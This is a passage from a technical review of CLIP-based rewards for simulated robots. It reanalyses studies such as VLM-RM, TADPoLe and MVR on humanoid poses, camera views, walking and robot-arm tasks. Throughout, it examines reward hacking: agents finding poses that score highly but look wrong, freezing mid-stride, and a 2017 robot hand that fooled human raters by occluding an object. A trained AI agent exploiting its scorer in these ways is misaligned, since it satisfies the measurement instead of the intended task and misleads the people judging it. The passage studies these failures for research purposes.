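Luo and colleagues reran VLM-RM as a comparison for their own method, TADPoLe. They used the same CLIP model, ViT-bigG-14, on the Humanoid and Dog bodies of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots.

The Control Suite has its own reward for standing, which Luo and colleagues describe as a measure of how straight the robot's spine is. Over five seeds, the CLIP-trained humanoid averaged 247 on this reward, compared with 288 for an agent trained directly on it and 254 for TADPoLe. The CLIP-trained agent therefore scored about 86% as high as the directly trained one, a good result given that CLIP had no access to the robot's joints.

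The other poses have no built-in reward, so the researchers paid 25 people through the survey platform Prolific to watch one video of each agent and say whether it matched the sentence. They counted a pose as learned if more than half said it did. They also showed participants the VLM-RM and TADPoLe videos together and asked which looked more natural. The vote counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

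| Sentence | Accepted VLM-RM | Accepted TADPoLe | Found TADPoLe more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 13 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 62.5% |
| "a person doing splits" | 16 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 62.5% |
| "a person kneeling" | 12 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 70.8% |
| "a dog standing" | 4 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 87.5% |

In the main results, VLM-RM gets a checkmark for lotus and a cross for kneeling, but the two differ by only one vote. With 25 voters, a count of 12 is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 30% to 67%, which suggests that viewers were split on both poses. The dog result was clearer, with 21 of 25 viewers rejecting it.

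The dog result weakens the view that ViT-bigG-14 is large enough. TADPoLe used the same body, learning algorithm and number of steps, and 21 of 25 viewers accepted its standing dog. The body can therefore stand in a way that people recognize, and the algorithm can learn to do it, so the CLIP reward is the likely cause of the CLIP-trained dog's failure. The paper doesn't describe what that dog did, so it may have held a wrong pose that scored highly or learned nothing.

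The naturalness votes are the closest this literature comes to measuring odd postures under a CLIP reward. Viewers preferred TADPoLe's version of every pose, by a modest margin for lotus and splits and a wide one for the dog. The percentages for the four poses match 24 answers, so one participant may not have answered. Viewers were asked to compare the two versions, so a preference for TADPoLe doesn't establish that the CLIP-trained pose looked contorted. They may also have preferred the robot that did the task better. Each comparison used only one pair of videos, and TADPoLe's behavior can vary between runs.

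In the same study, the scorer that worked best depended on the pose. A third scorer, LIV, is a CLIP-based model that its developers had fine-tuned on videos of robots. Of the 25 viewers, 22 accepted its splits, more than for either VLM-RM or TADPoLe. But only one accepted its kneeling, and its standing agent earned a return of 11.

### Why the two kneeling results differ

Using the same CLIP model, Rocamonde and colleagues report 100% success on kneeling, while Luo and colleagues report a narrow rejection. But the two experiments differed in many other ways.

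| | Original experiment | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | "a person kneeling" |
| Body | MuJoCo Humanoid-v4 | DeepMind Control Suite Humanoid |
| Learning algorithm | Soft actor-critic | TD-MPC, which plans ahead using a learned model of the environment |
| Training | 10 million steps in 100-step episodes | 2 million steps in 300-step episodes |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
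| Rendering | More realistic colors, fixed camera angled slightly down | Green grass and blue sky |
| Policy rated | Highest CLIP reward from four runs | Last one saved |
| Judge | One researcher with written rules, 100 episodes | 25 paid viewers without training, one video |

The choice of which saved policy to evaluate could matter a great deal. The original team picked the best of about 310 saved policies by CLIP reward, while the rerun used the policy it had when training stopped. If the agent's behavior drifts during training, picking the best will usually give a better policy. The rerun also trained for only about 6,700 episodes, against 100,000 in the original. TD-MPC may learn more from each step, so the raw counts may exaggerate the difference, but poses were still changing late in the TADPoLe runs. One agent given the sentence "a person standing with hands on hips" had learned to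 stand by step 1.5 million and had its hands in place by the end, at step 2 million.

The rerun's discount factor of 0.99 should have made a slow but correct kneel easier to learn, if the scorer rewarded it properly. In the earlier worked example, policy B had to reach the right pose within 7 steps to beat policy A. With the rerun's discount factor and 300-step episodes, B has 37 steps.

The wording of the prompt could help or hurt. CLIP's training data contained far more photographs of people kneeling than of robots kneeling, so "a person kneeling" may identify the posture better. But the image shows a plain jointed figure, so part of the reward may depend on how much it looks like a person rather than on its posture. Neither team tested the other's wording.

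The judges also applied different standards. The original rule requires both knees on the floor. According to the TADPoLe paper, its kneeling agent first learns to kneel on all fours and ends up on one knee. Sixteen of 25 viewers accepted TADPoLe's kneeling, but if they saw that final pose, the original rater would have had to fail it. Kneeling on one knee is kneeling in ordinary English, so the viewers were not wrong. The two studies measured success at different tasks under the same name. The original rule is stricter about the knees, but it could still pass odd-looking poses because it doesn't mention the back, arms or head.

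Having both sets of judges rate both sets of videos would take little work and would separate differences in behavior from differences in standards. Until then, it is best to treat the 100% figure as the result of a well-tuned setup with a favorable choice of policy, and the 48% figure as another team's result with the same scorer, less training and no selection of policies. The rerun may better predict what someone using CLIP as a reward will get on a first attempt.

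The TADPoLe results support the researchers who blame weak scorers on one point. Luo and colleagues show one humanoid that learned to stand with its hands on its hips and another with its hands above its head, from sentences that differed in only a few words. They judged the poses by eye, without a vote. TADPoLe's image-based version also scores one frame at a time, so a single picture holds enough information to teach the hands-on-hips pose. Scoring single pictures is therefore probably not why the CLIP-rewarded agent managed that pose in only 64% of episodes.

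### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the eight poses with an image–text model larger than ViT-bigG-14. The most recent rerun of VLM-RM, by a different group (Luo and colleagues, *MVR*, 2026), used the smaller ViT-H-14, the model that failed at kneeling. Unlike the original method, *MVR* added the CLIP score to the task reward of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. To save computing time, it also scored only one episode in nine and trained a small model to predict the scores of the others.

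The effect of adding the CLIP score differed greatly between static poses. Across three seeds, it raised the average return from 577 to 729 on the standing task and from 257 to 654 on the easier balancing task, but lowered it from 822 to 294 on the easier sitting task. The benchmark's success threshold is 800 for standing and balancing and 750 for sitting, so the CLIP score turned success at sitting into clear failure and left the other two tasks below the threshold. Returns on standing and balancing varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 335 for balancing), but the drop on sitting was much larger than the variation with or without the CLIP score.

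If a humanoid gets a lower return for sitting when CLIP is added to the reward, it may have found a pose that looks like sitting and scores well. It may also be exploiting errors in the small predictive model used for approximate scoring, just as an agent can exploit errors in CLIP. The paper reports returns for these runs but does not describe the postures.

The same group compared two versions of ViCLIP, a model that matches video with text, within its own method. One has 428 million parameters and the other 150 million. They conclude that size helps, because the larger model did better on three of four tasks. The evidence is weak for the two static tasks. The standing returns were 918.6 and 918.0, and the larger model's 67-point lead on the harder sitting task was well within the variation between seeds.

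An engineer could also test the effect of scale without any training. They could pose the simulated robot by hand with its arms properly crossed, with its hands only touching and with its arms at its sides, then compute each image's CLIP similarity to the prompt under every available model. If the crossed arms scored highest only under the newest models, that would be good evidence that scale fixes the posture. If the three images scored about the same under every model, a larger one would be unlikely to help.

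## What the camera and the rendering hide

Scoring hand-posed robots would also test the effects of camera placement and the simulator's scene colors, which are unrelated to CLIP's size. Either can change the reward even when the robot's joints don't move.

### New colors and a new camera

Humanoid-v4 has default colors and a camera that moves with the robot. Rocamonde and colleagues changed both, then compared kneeling success in three of the four combinations of default and changed settings.

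| Camera | Colors | Kneeling success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, moving with the robot | Original | 36% |
| Original, moving with the robot | More realistic | 91% |
| Fixed, angled slightly down | More realistic | 100% |

They replaced the moving camera because it can make some of the poses impossible to evaluate. They don't say which poses, or whether this was a problem for CLIP, the human rater or both. If the rater watched through the same camera, a poor angle could lower the measured success rate without changing how often the robot knelt.

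On the project page, the team calls the color change the most important one, but nobody tried the new camera with the old colors. A better angle might have helped more when most episodes were failing than when only a few were.

The comparison also complicates the argument that larger CLIP models work better. All three rows presumably used ViT-bigG-14, the only CLIP model with which agents learned to kneel, and it reached only 36% with the simulator's default graphics. Researchers who tested the largest model with those graphics could easily have concluded that it was too weak. The TADPoLe rerun used another color scheme, which may account for part of its lower kneeling result.

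### A mountain that CLIP could not read

Rocamonde and colleagues had changed the humanoid's colors because of an earlier result in MountainCar, a simple test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a flag on a hilltop. The standard rendering is a bare line drawing. They placed the car at each point along the track and computed the CLIP reward for "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag".

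In the plain version, the reward was highest at roughly the right place but poorly shaped elsewhere, and no agent learned the task. With textures added to the mountain and the car, and with goal-baseline regularization, the reward followed the slope of the hill. Agents trained on the textured version succeeded every time at most regularization strengths.

The goal scored about highest, but the scores along the way did little to guide the agent to it, unlike in failures where a wrong pose outscores the right one. The car may have stopped at a minor peak in the reward, which would count as a static configuration, or it may have learned nothing. The paper doesn't describe the car's behavior.

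The result fits the researchers' view that CLIP struggles with simulator images unlike photographs, but agents learned CartPole with a 100% success rate even though its rendering is just as plain. A tilting pole may be easier for CLIP to recognize than a small car moving along a line. The new textures also did more than add realism, since the team chose them to make the picture resemble a car at the peak of a mountain, which is nearly what the text prompt describes.

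Evidence from a different use of CLIP suggests that the general scene can dominate a CLIP score. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined a score meant to warn of collisions in a simulated car race. The score is an image's average similarity to four captions about safe driving minus its average similarity to four captions about danger. It fell before collisions, but it fell almost as much when the researchers negated the safe captions, and it rose when they substituted captions about unrelated scenes. They conclude that the score mainly tracks whether the image looks like a racing car on a track.

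Those experiments did not include humanoids. If a CLIP reward for kneeling works the same way, part of it depends on how much the image looks like a robot in a room. An unchanging background would do no harm, but the agent controls how much of the robot's body is visible by moving it.

### One view cannot fix a knee's height

Realistic colors do not solve a geometric problem. A picture has two dimensions, so points at different distances can land on the same spot.

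Take a camera that is far away and pitched down by an angle $\theta$. For a point at height $z$ above the floor and at distance $d$ along the floor, measured away from the camera, the vertical position in the picture is

$$v = z\cos\theta + d\sin\theta$$

up to a constant and a scale factor. A raised knee and a knee on the floor farther back therefore coincide when

$$\Delta d = z\cot\theta$$

With a camera angle of $\theta = 20°$, a knee 10 cm above the floor appears at the same image point as a knee resting on the floor about 27 cm farther away. Rocamonde and colleagues don't give their camera's angle, so 20° is only an illustration. Their rating rule excludes kneeling in the air, but this ambiguity could hide such an error from both CLIP and a rater watching the same video.

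At a steeper angle of 45 degrees, the floor point is only 10 cm farther back, but the knee also moves less in the picture when it is raised. From directly overhead, the picture doesn't show height at all.

Other cues in the image can distinguish the two knee positions. A knee on the floor touches its shadow, while a raised knee is separated from it. A knee farther back may be hidden behind the other leg. It also looks about 9% smaller if the camera is 2.65 meters from the nearer position, but this difference shrinks toward zero as the camera moves away. The thigh and shin have fixed lengths, so moving a knee by 27 cm usually moves other joints too. These cues help only if the simulator draws them and CLIP's score responds to them. None of the studies discussed here tests this, for example by switching shadows on and off.

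### Poses that look right only from the front

Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, found actual poses that exploit a single view. They built a collection of 2.5 million configurations of a simulated humanoid with a cube beside it. For each of 256 descriptions, such as "headstand" or "holding a blue box", they retrieved the configuration with the highest similarity score from a front camera. They then repeated the search using the average score from three cameras, one in front and one 45 degrees to each side:

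$$S(q, x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} S_k(q, x)$$

Here $q$ is the configuration, $x$ is the description, and $S_k$ is the cosine similarity for camera $k$.

Some poses that scored highest from the front looked wrong from the side. In one yoga pose, the body hid a misplaced leg. A robot that seemed to be holding the box was far from it. Others were leaning too far to stay up.

The table gives the average scores from three directions. All the poses were chosen using EVA02-E-14+, a large CLIP-style model, and the ViT-bigG-14 rows give a second model's scores for the same poses. This ViT-bigG-14 was trained on different data from the one used to train the humanoid to kneel. The camera at 22.5 degrees was not used to choose any pose.

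| Scoring model | Cameras used to choose the pose | Front | 22.5° to the side | 45° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-E-14+ | One | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.584 |
| EVA02-E-14+ | Three | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.610 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | One | 0.277 | 0.266 | 0.255 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | Three | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.272 |

Poses chosen from the front lose much of their advantage once the camera moves, and three other models showed the same pattern. With ViT-bigG-14, the two sets of poses score almost the same from the front but differ by about 0.017 from 45 degrees to the side. An agent rewarded from a front camera therefore has almost no incentive to prefer the pose that also scores well from other angles.

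These poses came from searching a collection, not from training, so the unstable ones are less worrying: a robot subject to gravity would fall out of them. Poses that hide a leg or leave a box out of reach are a more serious problem because a robot can hold them indefinitely.

### Has an agent played to the camera?

Luo and colleagues noted in *MVR* that frontal views have an advantage, but the main results for VLM-RM, TADPoLe and *MVR* include no agent that learned to turn, lean or move towards the camera to raise its score.

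Turning toward the camera may not have raised the robot's discounted return. As an invented example, suppose a kneel scores 0.29 from the side and 0.30 from the front, and turning takes 10 steps at 0.27. Over a 100-step episode without discounting, the robot loses 0.2 while turning and gains 0.9 afterward. With the discount factor of 0.95 in the VLM-RM humanoid runs, it loses about 0.16 and gains only 0.12, so staying put is better. With the TADPoLe rerun's discount factor of 0.99 and 300-step episodes, turning is worthwhile again, with a loss of 0.19 and a gain of about 0.86. CLIP could therefore score frontal views higher without affecting the robot's behavior.

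A robot rewarded for kneeling could harmlessly turn to face the camera if it kept kneeling. The turn becomes degenerate when the view makes up for a bad pose, for instance when a crouch seen from the front outscores a kneel seen from the side. An engineer could check for this by replaying a trained agent's episodes through a camera that wasn't used for the reward. A large drop in score would suggest that the agent had learned something specific to its training view.

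The grasping robot that Skalse and colleagues recall was a simulated hand that fooled people, not CLIP. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from human preferences. Raters picked the better of two short clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. When the hand was in front of the object, it looked to the raters as if it were grasping it. They approved these clips, so the reward model learned to reward the trick. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

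The trick with the hand relied on the same ambiguity as the raised knee, because the hand could overlap the object in the image from anywhere along the camera's line of sight. Cachet and colleagues' distant box shows that a score computed from a single image can be wrong for the same reason. It is unknown whether a CLIP-trained agent would learn this trick.

### Adding cameras

The obvious remedy is to score several views at once. Luo and colleagues propose this as future work for TADPoLe, since a simulator can render a scene from any angle. Cachet and colleagues tested it on retrieved poses and also trained agents on three-view scores. However, they did not train agents on one view for comparison, so their evidence that extra views help is limited to retrieved poses.

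Rendering and scoring three views takes three times as much computation as one. To avoid this, Cachet and colleagues trained a small network to predict the averaged image embedding directly from the robot's joint positions. For 256 configurations, it cut the computing time from 21 seconds to about half a millisecond. Such a network learns from rendered images, so it can reproduce any errors common to all three views. GROVE, covered later, also scores poses without rendering them.

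Averaging can favor a wrong pose that scores well from only one camera. If a wrong pose scores 0.32 from the front and 0.25 from each side, its average is 0.273, which is higher than that of a correct pose that scores 0.27 from all three. Taking the lowest of the three scores would prevent this, but it would penalize a correct pose that one camera can't show, such as crossed arms seen from behind.

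Camera placement also matters. Cachet and colleagues' cameras are all on the same side of the robot, so a robot could still increase its reward by facing that way. *MVR* uses four cameras at right angles. A quarter turn away from one camera turns the robot towards another, so turning doesn't increase its reward on average.

For each episode it renders, *MVR* picks one of its four cameras at random, which takes no more computation than using a single fixed camera. It then trains a model to predict, from the robot's physical state, which of two videos matched the sentence better. A second training term pushes the model to represent two episodes as similar when their videos are similar, which should reduce the influence of any one viewpoint.

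The group also trained agents with each camera alone. The table shows the average return over three seeds, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Running | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Crossing slopes | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sitting, harder version | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

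Luo and colleagues report that going from one view to four raised returns by 96 to 98 points on the last three tasks. Those gains match the difference between the random-camera and 90-degree columns. Compared with the best single camera, the gain falls to 77 points on slopes and 33 on sitting, and returns on running are 126 points lower. Random views are therefore a good choice when the best angle isn't known in advance, but a well-chosen camera was better for running.

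In the sitting task, both side cameras did better than the other two, and Luo and colleagues explain that the distance between robot and chair is easier to judge from the side. The differences are only suggestive, because returns had standard deviations of 109 to 211 across seeds. These agents also received the benchmark's task reward and a score for video, so the table doesn't show how the choice of camera affects an agent trained on CLIP similarity alone.

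Adding camera views can also lower success rates. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports tests on ten simple robot-arm tasks with GPT-5 and Gemini as the scorers instead of CLIP. Agents succeeded more often when the scorer received images only from an external camera than when it received them only from a camera on the robot's wrist or from both. This is probably because the gripper often blocks or fills the wrist camera's view.

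Tetteh and Fleming provide the cleanest measurement of how viewpoint affects CLIP itself. They rendered the same simulator states through four cameras, so only the picture changed, and compared the score shortly before a collision with the score at collision-free moments in the same episode. In the car race, the score from the driver's viewpoint fell by about 0.45 standard deviations before a collision. Scores from the chase camera and two overhead cameras showed no clear change.

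The researchers predicted that the driver's viewpoint would also work best in two other environments, but it did not. In a task where a car must press buttons, three of the four views gave a signal. In a simple navigation task, only the overhead views did. The researchers suspected that hazards were easier to see from above, but making the hazards taller did not clearly change the result. Their main tests used ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, and the agents never trained on the score, but the best camera in one environment was still useless in another.

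## Can single frames teach an agent to walk?

Adding cameras captures more of the robot's body, but each image still shows only one instant. Walking has no single frame that represents its goal. With a reward computed separately for each frame, a robot that can freeze in the best-scoring frame of its stride earns at least as much as one that keeps walking.

Besides freezing, a robot can earn a walker's reward by walking backwards or marching on the spot. Without discounting, the return is the sum of the frame scores, so their order doesn't matter. A robot that goes through the poses of a forward stride in reverse therefore earns as much as one that walks forwards. If the camera travels with the robot, marching on the spot earns about the same too, because the images hardly differ. Discounting gives early frames more weight but still doesn't reward one direction over the other.

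### When freezing stops paying

Let $h$ be the highest score among the poses the robot can hold still, and $\bar{s}$ the average score over a stride. Once the robot is in position, freezing earns at least as much as walking only if

$$h \ge \bar{s}$$

Freezing mid-stride should be easier for a four-legged robot than for a humanoid, and hardest when the best-scoring frames show the robot in mid-air. A four-legged robot can lift one paw and balance on the other three. A humanoid can stop when both feet are on the ground with its weight between them, and because its legs are far apart then, the frame probably looks much like walking. If it stopped while one leg was swinging, it would usually topple, because its weight would not be above the standing foot. Running includes moments with both feet in the air, a pose no robot can hold.

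An agent may not discover walking even if it earns more reward than standing still. As an invented example, suppose half the frames of a stride score 0.30 but show poses the robot can't hold, and the other half score 0.26, for an average of 0.28. The best pose the robot can hold scores 0.27, and lying on the floor scores 0.22. Over a 300-timestep episode, the length in the TADPoLe study, standing still in the best pose earns 81 and perfect walking earns 84. A robot that walks for 100 timesteps and then falls earns only 72. It must walk for 250 timesteps before falling to match standing still. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, it must walk for 157, which is still a long time for an agent that is only starting to take steps.

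The background can also weaken the argument, because a fixed camera shows where the robot is. If the prompt names a place, such as the flag on the hill in MountainCar, single frames can reward travel toward it, and the agent learns to get there and stay. The prompt "a person walking" names no place, and with a fixed camera the robot may lose reward as it shrinks into the distance or leaves the picture.

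A camera that follows the robot removes most of the information about how far it has traveled. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the DeepMind Control Suite humanoid for another simulator, the camera sits three meters to one side and moves with the torso. The robot stays in the middle of the picture, so a single frame doesn't show its progress if the ground looks the same everywhere. Zhang and colleagues subtract some of an image's similarity to the starting frame, which reduces the reward for staying in the starting pose, but a robot could still move into a different pose and freeze there.

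### Walking returns for the humanoid and the dog

In the TADPoLe study, the main experiment on walking, Luo and colleagues trained agents on "a person walking" and "a dog walking" with the same setup as in their pose experiments. They compared their video method, Video-TADPoLe, with three others. LIV, the fine-tuned CLIP model from the pose experiments, scores one frame at a time. ViCLIP-RM extends VLM-RM to video by taking the cosine similarity between the sentence and eight frames. Text2Reward uses no images. Instead, a language model writes a reward formula from simulator measurements such as speed and joint positions.

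The table gives the return under the simulator's own walking reward, with the standard deviation across five seeds where the researchers report it. It also shows whether most of the 25 paid viewers agreed that the video matched the sentence.

| Reward used in training | Humanoid return | Viewers accepted | Dog return | Viewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | 0.65 | No | 16.9 | No |
| Text2Reward | 3.4 | No | 63.2 | No |
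| ViCLIP-RM | 25.5 ± 40.5 | Yes | 14.7 ± 9.8 | No |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.6 ± 48.2 | Yes | 60.2 ± 8.8 | Yes |
| Simulator's walking reward | 275.1 ± 9.2 | Yes | 280.1 ± 3.1 | Yes |

Agents trained on the simulator's reward learned to walk with both the humanoid and the dog, so the bodies and the algorithm are capable of it. Video-TADPoLe reached about 53% of those agents' return with the humanoid and 21% with the dog.

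LIV is the only single-frame scorer in the table, but it is a poor test of the frozen-stride argument. The humanoid trained with it earned almost no reward even when the task was only to stand. A humanoid that can't stand hasn't frozen in a good-looking stride, so its return of 0.65 looks like a learning failure.

The table also doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing several frames. Luo and colleagues tried Video-TADPoLe with windows of one, two, four and eight frames and reported the best setting for each task, which was four for the dog. The published results don't include the walking return for a one-frame window. That would have been the cleanest available test of whether single frames can teach walking, because a one-frame window uses the same video model to score single pictures.

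### What the simulator counts as walking

Viewers' judgments conflicted with the simulator's returns in two cases. They accepted the ViCLIP-RM humanoid, although its average return was 9% of what the agent trained on the simulator's reward achieved. They also rejected the Text2Reward dog but accepted the Video-TADPoLe dog, whose return was slightly lower.

The ManiSkill code shows roughly what such a reward measures, though it is not the exact formula that Luo and colleagues used. At each step, it multiplies scores for speed, an upright torso and head height by a small adjustment for effort. The speed score rises linearly from 0 at rest to 1 at one meter per second. The torso score stays at its maximum until the robot leans more than about 26 degrees, and the head-height score reaches its maximum when the head is 1.4 meters up.

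No reward term measures whether the legs alternate or the shoulders are level, so a robot could shuffle along with a moderate lean and lose little reward. ManiSkill's active walking task rewards speed along one fixed axis, while a disabled version in the same file rewards speed in any horizontal direction, so it would give a humanoid stepping sideways the full speed reward.

The active version also averages the product with a constant 1, so a humanoid that stands upright without moving earns half the maximum. If the Control Suite also gives some reward for posture alone, some of the lower returns in the table may reflect standing rather than walking.

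### The sideways humanoid and the frozen dog

Luo and colleagues describe two odd behaviors under ViCLIP-RM. The humanoid learned to take steps, but sideways and with an unnaturally lopsided posture. The dog learned to hold one pose indefinitely. The paper doesn't describe the pose, so it is unclear whether the dog stood in mid-stride, as the argument predicts, or in a position that had little to do with walking.

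The sideways gait is easy to miss in either kind of test. Most viewers accepted it as a person walking, which is reasonable because the prompt doesn't specify a forward or graceful walk. When viewers compared it directly with Video-TADPoLe's walk, 84% found Video-TADPoLe's more natural. A motion prior, covered in a later section, might rule out the lopsided posture without changing the scorer.

It is also unclear how often the sideways gait appeared. The humanoid's returns over five runs had a mean of 25.5 and a standard deviation of 40.5, so the runs must have differed greatly. Four runs with returns near 5 and one near 106 would give about the same figures. The description and the viewers' vote may therefore reflect a minority of the runs.

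Both behaviors came from a scorer that takes eight frames as input, so the published results aren't evidence that scoring single frames causes freezing. The arithmetic for single frames still holds, but the frozen dog weakens the case for the remedy that Luo and colleagues draw from it. The dog froze even though its scorer's input contained enough information to distinguish a still clip from a moving one.

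One possible reason is that eight consecutive frames span less than a fifth of a second at the ManiSkill humanoid's 40 control steps per second, while a person's step takes about half a second. A walking robot's pose changes so little in such a clip that it may look almost the same as a frozen one. This can't be the whole explanation, since Video-TADPoLe did best on the dog with only four frames. The other likely reason is that ViCLIP's score depends mostly on appearance. The version in this study started from ViT-L-14, an image model, and "a dog walking" may match any clear picture of a dog with its legs apart.

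To tell the two explanations apart, one could copy a single frame from a good walk eight times, score the copies as a clip, and compare that score with the real clip's. If the scores barely differ, the scorer is responding to how the dog looks. If the gap widens when the eight frames are spread over a full stride, the clips were too short.

The first version of the TADPoLe paper, from July 2024, contains more direct evidence about single frames. Luo and colleagues report that VLM-RM, which scores single frames, kept the humanoid upright but did not lead it to move much. They also report that the dog struck a pose and held it under both VLM-RM and ViCLIP-RM. Both VLM-RM results are what the argument predicts.

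The published version drops both remarks without explanation. The first version's results table also has no figures for VLM-RM, although according to its caption Video-TADPoLe greatly outperforms it. VLM-RM agents had been trained, since viewers in a further vote compared their walking videos with those of the image-based TADPoLe. The viewers found TADPoLe's more natural 83% of the time for the person and 92% for the dog, but the vote doesn't establish whether either robot walked.

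The two versions suggest that extra frames changed the humanoid's behavior but not the dog's. The humanoid mostly stood still under the single-frame scorer and stepped sideways under the video scorer, even though the video scorer started from a much smaller CLIP model than the ViT-bigG-14 used for VLM-RM. The dog, which can hold more poses without falling, froze under both. This pattern fits the argument about balance, but the evidence for it is two withdrawn sentences and one unstable set of runs.

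### A small signal for movement

Video-TADPoLe's walking results depended heavily on its settings. Luo and colleagues tried five combinations of weights for the alignment and reconstruction terms. The humanoid's standing return stayed between 196 and 262, while its walking return ranged from 2.7 to 226. Removing the logarithm-like compression reduced the walking return from 226 to under 5, but the standing return only from 267 to 240.

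They chose the weights partly by looking at the true return for walking. This somewhat favors their method in the comparison with ViCLIP-RM, because an engineer who turns to a text-based reward usually has no true return to tune against. The weights that gave 226 in the tuning test gave only 145.6 in the main comparison, so the results also depend on the random seeds.

The researchers plotted the return from Video-TADPoLe's own reward beside the true return, and the two rose together during training. The axis runs from 160 to 240 for Video-TADPoLe's return and from 0 to 200 for the true return. If the curves roughly fill those ranges, a humanoid that hardly walks already gets about two-thirds of the Video-TADPoLe return that the trained walker gets. The difference between standing and walking would then be a modest part of the total, and a small distortion could erase it.

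There are no matching curves for ViCLIP-RM or VLM-RM, so nobody can tell whether the frozen dog had found a degenerate static pose that the scorer rewarded highly or had failed to learn and scored poorly.

### Comparing each frame with a moving target

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a frozen or shuffling gait in a legged robot trained only on CLIP's scores for individual frames. *MoCLIP* (2025), a paper on generating human movement from text, observes that CLIP's training on text–image pairs was not designed to capture progression over time or fine details of movement. It offers this as a reason for fine-tuning CLIP, not as a result from trained robots.

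In the closest recent experiment, *NIL* (2025) trains a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree H1, to imitate a walking video made by a diffusion model. Its reward includes a different kind of frame score, which measures how much the robot's shape in the simulation overlaps with its shape in the video. Such a score can avoid the frozen-stride problem if the target changes at every time step, because a robot that freezes matches one frame of the video and misses the next.

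The researchers trained the robot with different parts of the reward. The environment reward measures speed and stability. The last column measures the distance from recorded human movement, so lower is better.

| Reward terms | Environment reward | Distance from recorded movement |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 396.1 | 46.4 |
| All but the overlap score | 381.4 | 82.9 |
| All but video similarity | 387.3 | 54.3 |
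| Overlap score only | 328.4 | 101.6 |
| Video similarity only | 369.6 | 56.8 |
| Regularization (smoothing terms) only | 363.6 | 93.5 |
| Expert | 400 | 0 |

The overlap score alone gave the worst result on both measures, so a moving target was not enough to produce a good walk. Video similarity alone produced movement much closer to a human's, though the researchers still found that it looked implausible. The environment reward is a poor measure of walking quality here, because the smoothing terms alone reached 91% of the expert's reward while the movement stayed far from human walking.

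When the two scores were used together, the picture-based score mattered more than the video score. Removing the picture-based score raised the distance from 46.4 to 82.9, while removing the video score raised it only to 54.3. Individual frames can therefore provide useful information about a gait when each has its own target and other terms keep the movement smooth. A sentence like "a person walking" instead gives every frame the same target.

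## Does a high score mean the robot moved the object?

A sentence such as "a person walking" describes the robot itself, but the sentences researchers give robot arms usually describe another object, such as a drawer or a door. The arm is often the most prominent thing in the picture, so a gripper in the right place might raise the score even if the drawer stays shut.

### Ten robot-arm tasks

The fullest results for CLIP come from the TADPoLe study by Luo and colleagues. They used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and pushes objects. They trained some agents on CLIP similarity, using VLM-RM with ViT-bigG-14, and others on TADPoLe's image-based reward. They added a success signal, multiplied by 2, to both rewards. Each agent trained for 700,000 steps, then made 30 test attempts. An appendix gives results for agents trained on the success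 signal alone.

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Success signal alone | Success signal and CLIP similarity | Success signal and TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer close | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Door close | 99.7 | 79.7 | 100 |
| Button press | 86.7 | 30.0 | 73.0 |
| Lever pull | 0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Drawer open | 74.7 | 10.0 | 45.3 |
| Window open | 94.3 | 9.7 | 74.0 |
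| Soccer | 12.7 | 5.3 | 25.0 |
| Coffee push | 46.3 | 4.0 | 18.6 |
| Door open | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Window close | 93.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Mean | 60.7 | 25.0 | 50.6 |

The 25.0% average overstates how much the arm learned from CLIP. CLIP-trained agents did best at closing a drawer, but agents trained without a CLIP score did that 99.3% of the time. Adding CLIP similarity lowered success on seven of the ten tasks, which Luo and colleagues call surprising. On lever pull, though, only the CLIP-trained agents ever succeeded. TADPoLe's reward also lowered the average, but some agents trained with it learned to open the door, which no agents trained with CLIP similarity or without either reward did.

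The spread between seeds suggests that CLIP similarity did not make the arms clumsy, but left most agents unable to do the task and a few able to do it reliably. For opening a window, the mean success rate is 9.7% with a standard deviation of 29.0, exactly what one agent with 29 successes in 30 attempts and nine agents with none would give. The figures for opening a drawer match one agent that always succeeded and nine that never did, and those for pressing a button match three that always succeeded and seven that never did.

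The failures have two plausible explanations. The arm may have found a high-scoring pose and stayed there, which would be degenerate behavior. Or the CLIP score may have been so uneven that the agent followed small, meaningless differences and seldom reached the success signal, which would be a learning failure. Luo and colleagues report success rates for these runs but neither CLIP scores nor descriptions of what the arms did, so we can't conclude that the agents exploited the scorer. A simple test would be to compare the nine failed agents with the one that learned to open the window. If the failed agents ended their episodes with CLIP scores as high as the successful agent's, they had found something that scored as well as an open window.

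### With no success signal at all

Fu and colleagues came closest to testing the score alone. They trained agents on ten Meta-World tasks for a million steps with five seeds. Agents rewarded only with a similarity score succeeded 0% of the time on every task, including closing a drawer, with or without goal-baseline regularization. The default scorer was LIV, which is fine-tuned on robot videos, so this fine-tuning did not prevent the failures.

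We can learn little about the scorer from some of these failures. One task is to move the gripper to a marked position, but its sentence, "Reach a goal position", doesn't specify where. Every method in the study, including those with a success signal, failed on two other tasks, inserting a peg and moving a puck to a target. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the need to grasp an object and then carry it somewhere.

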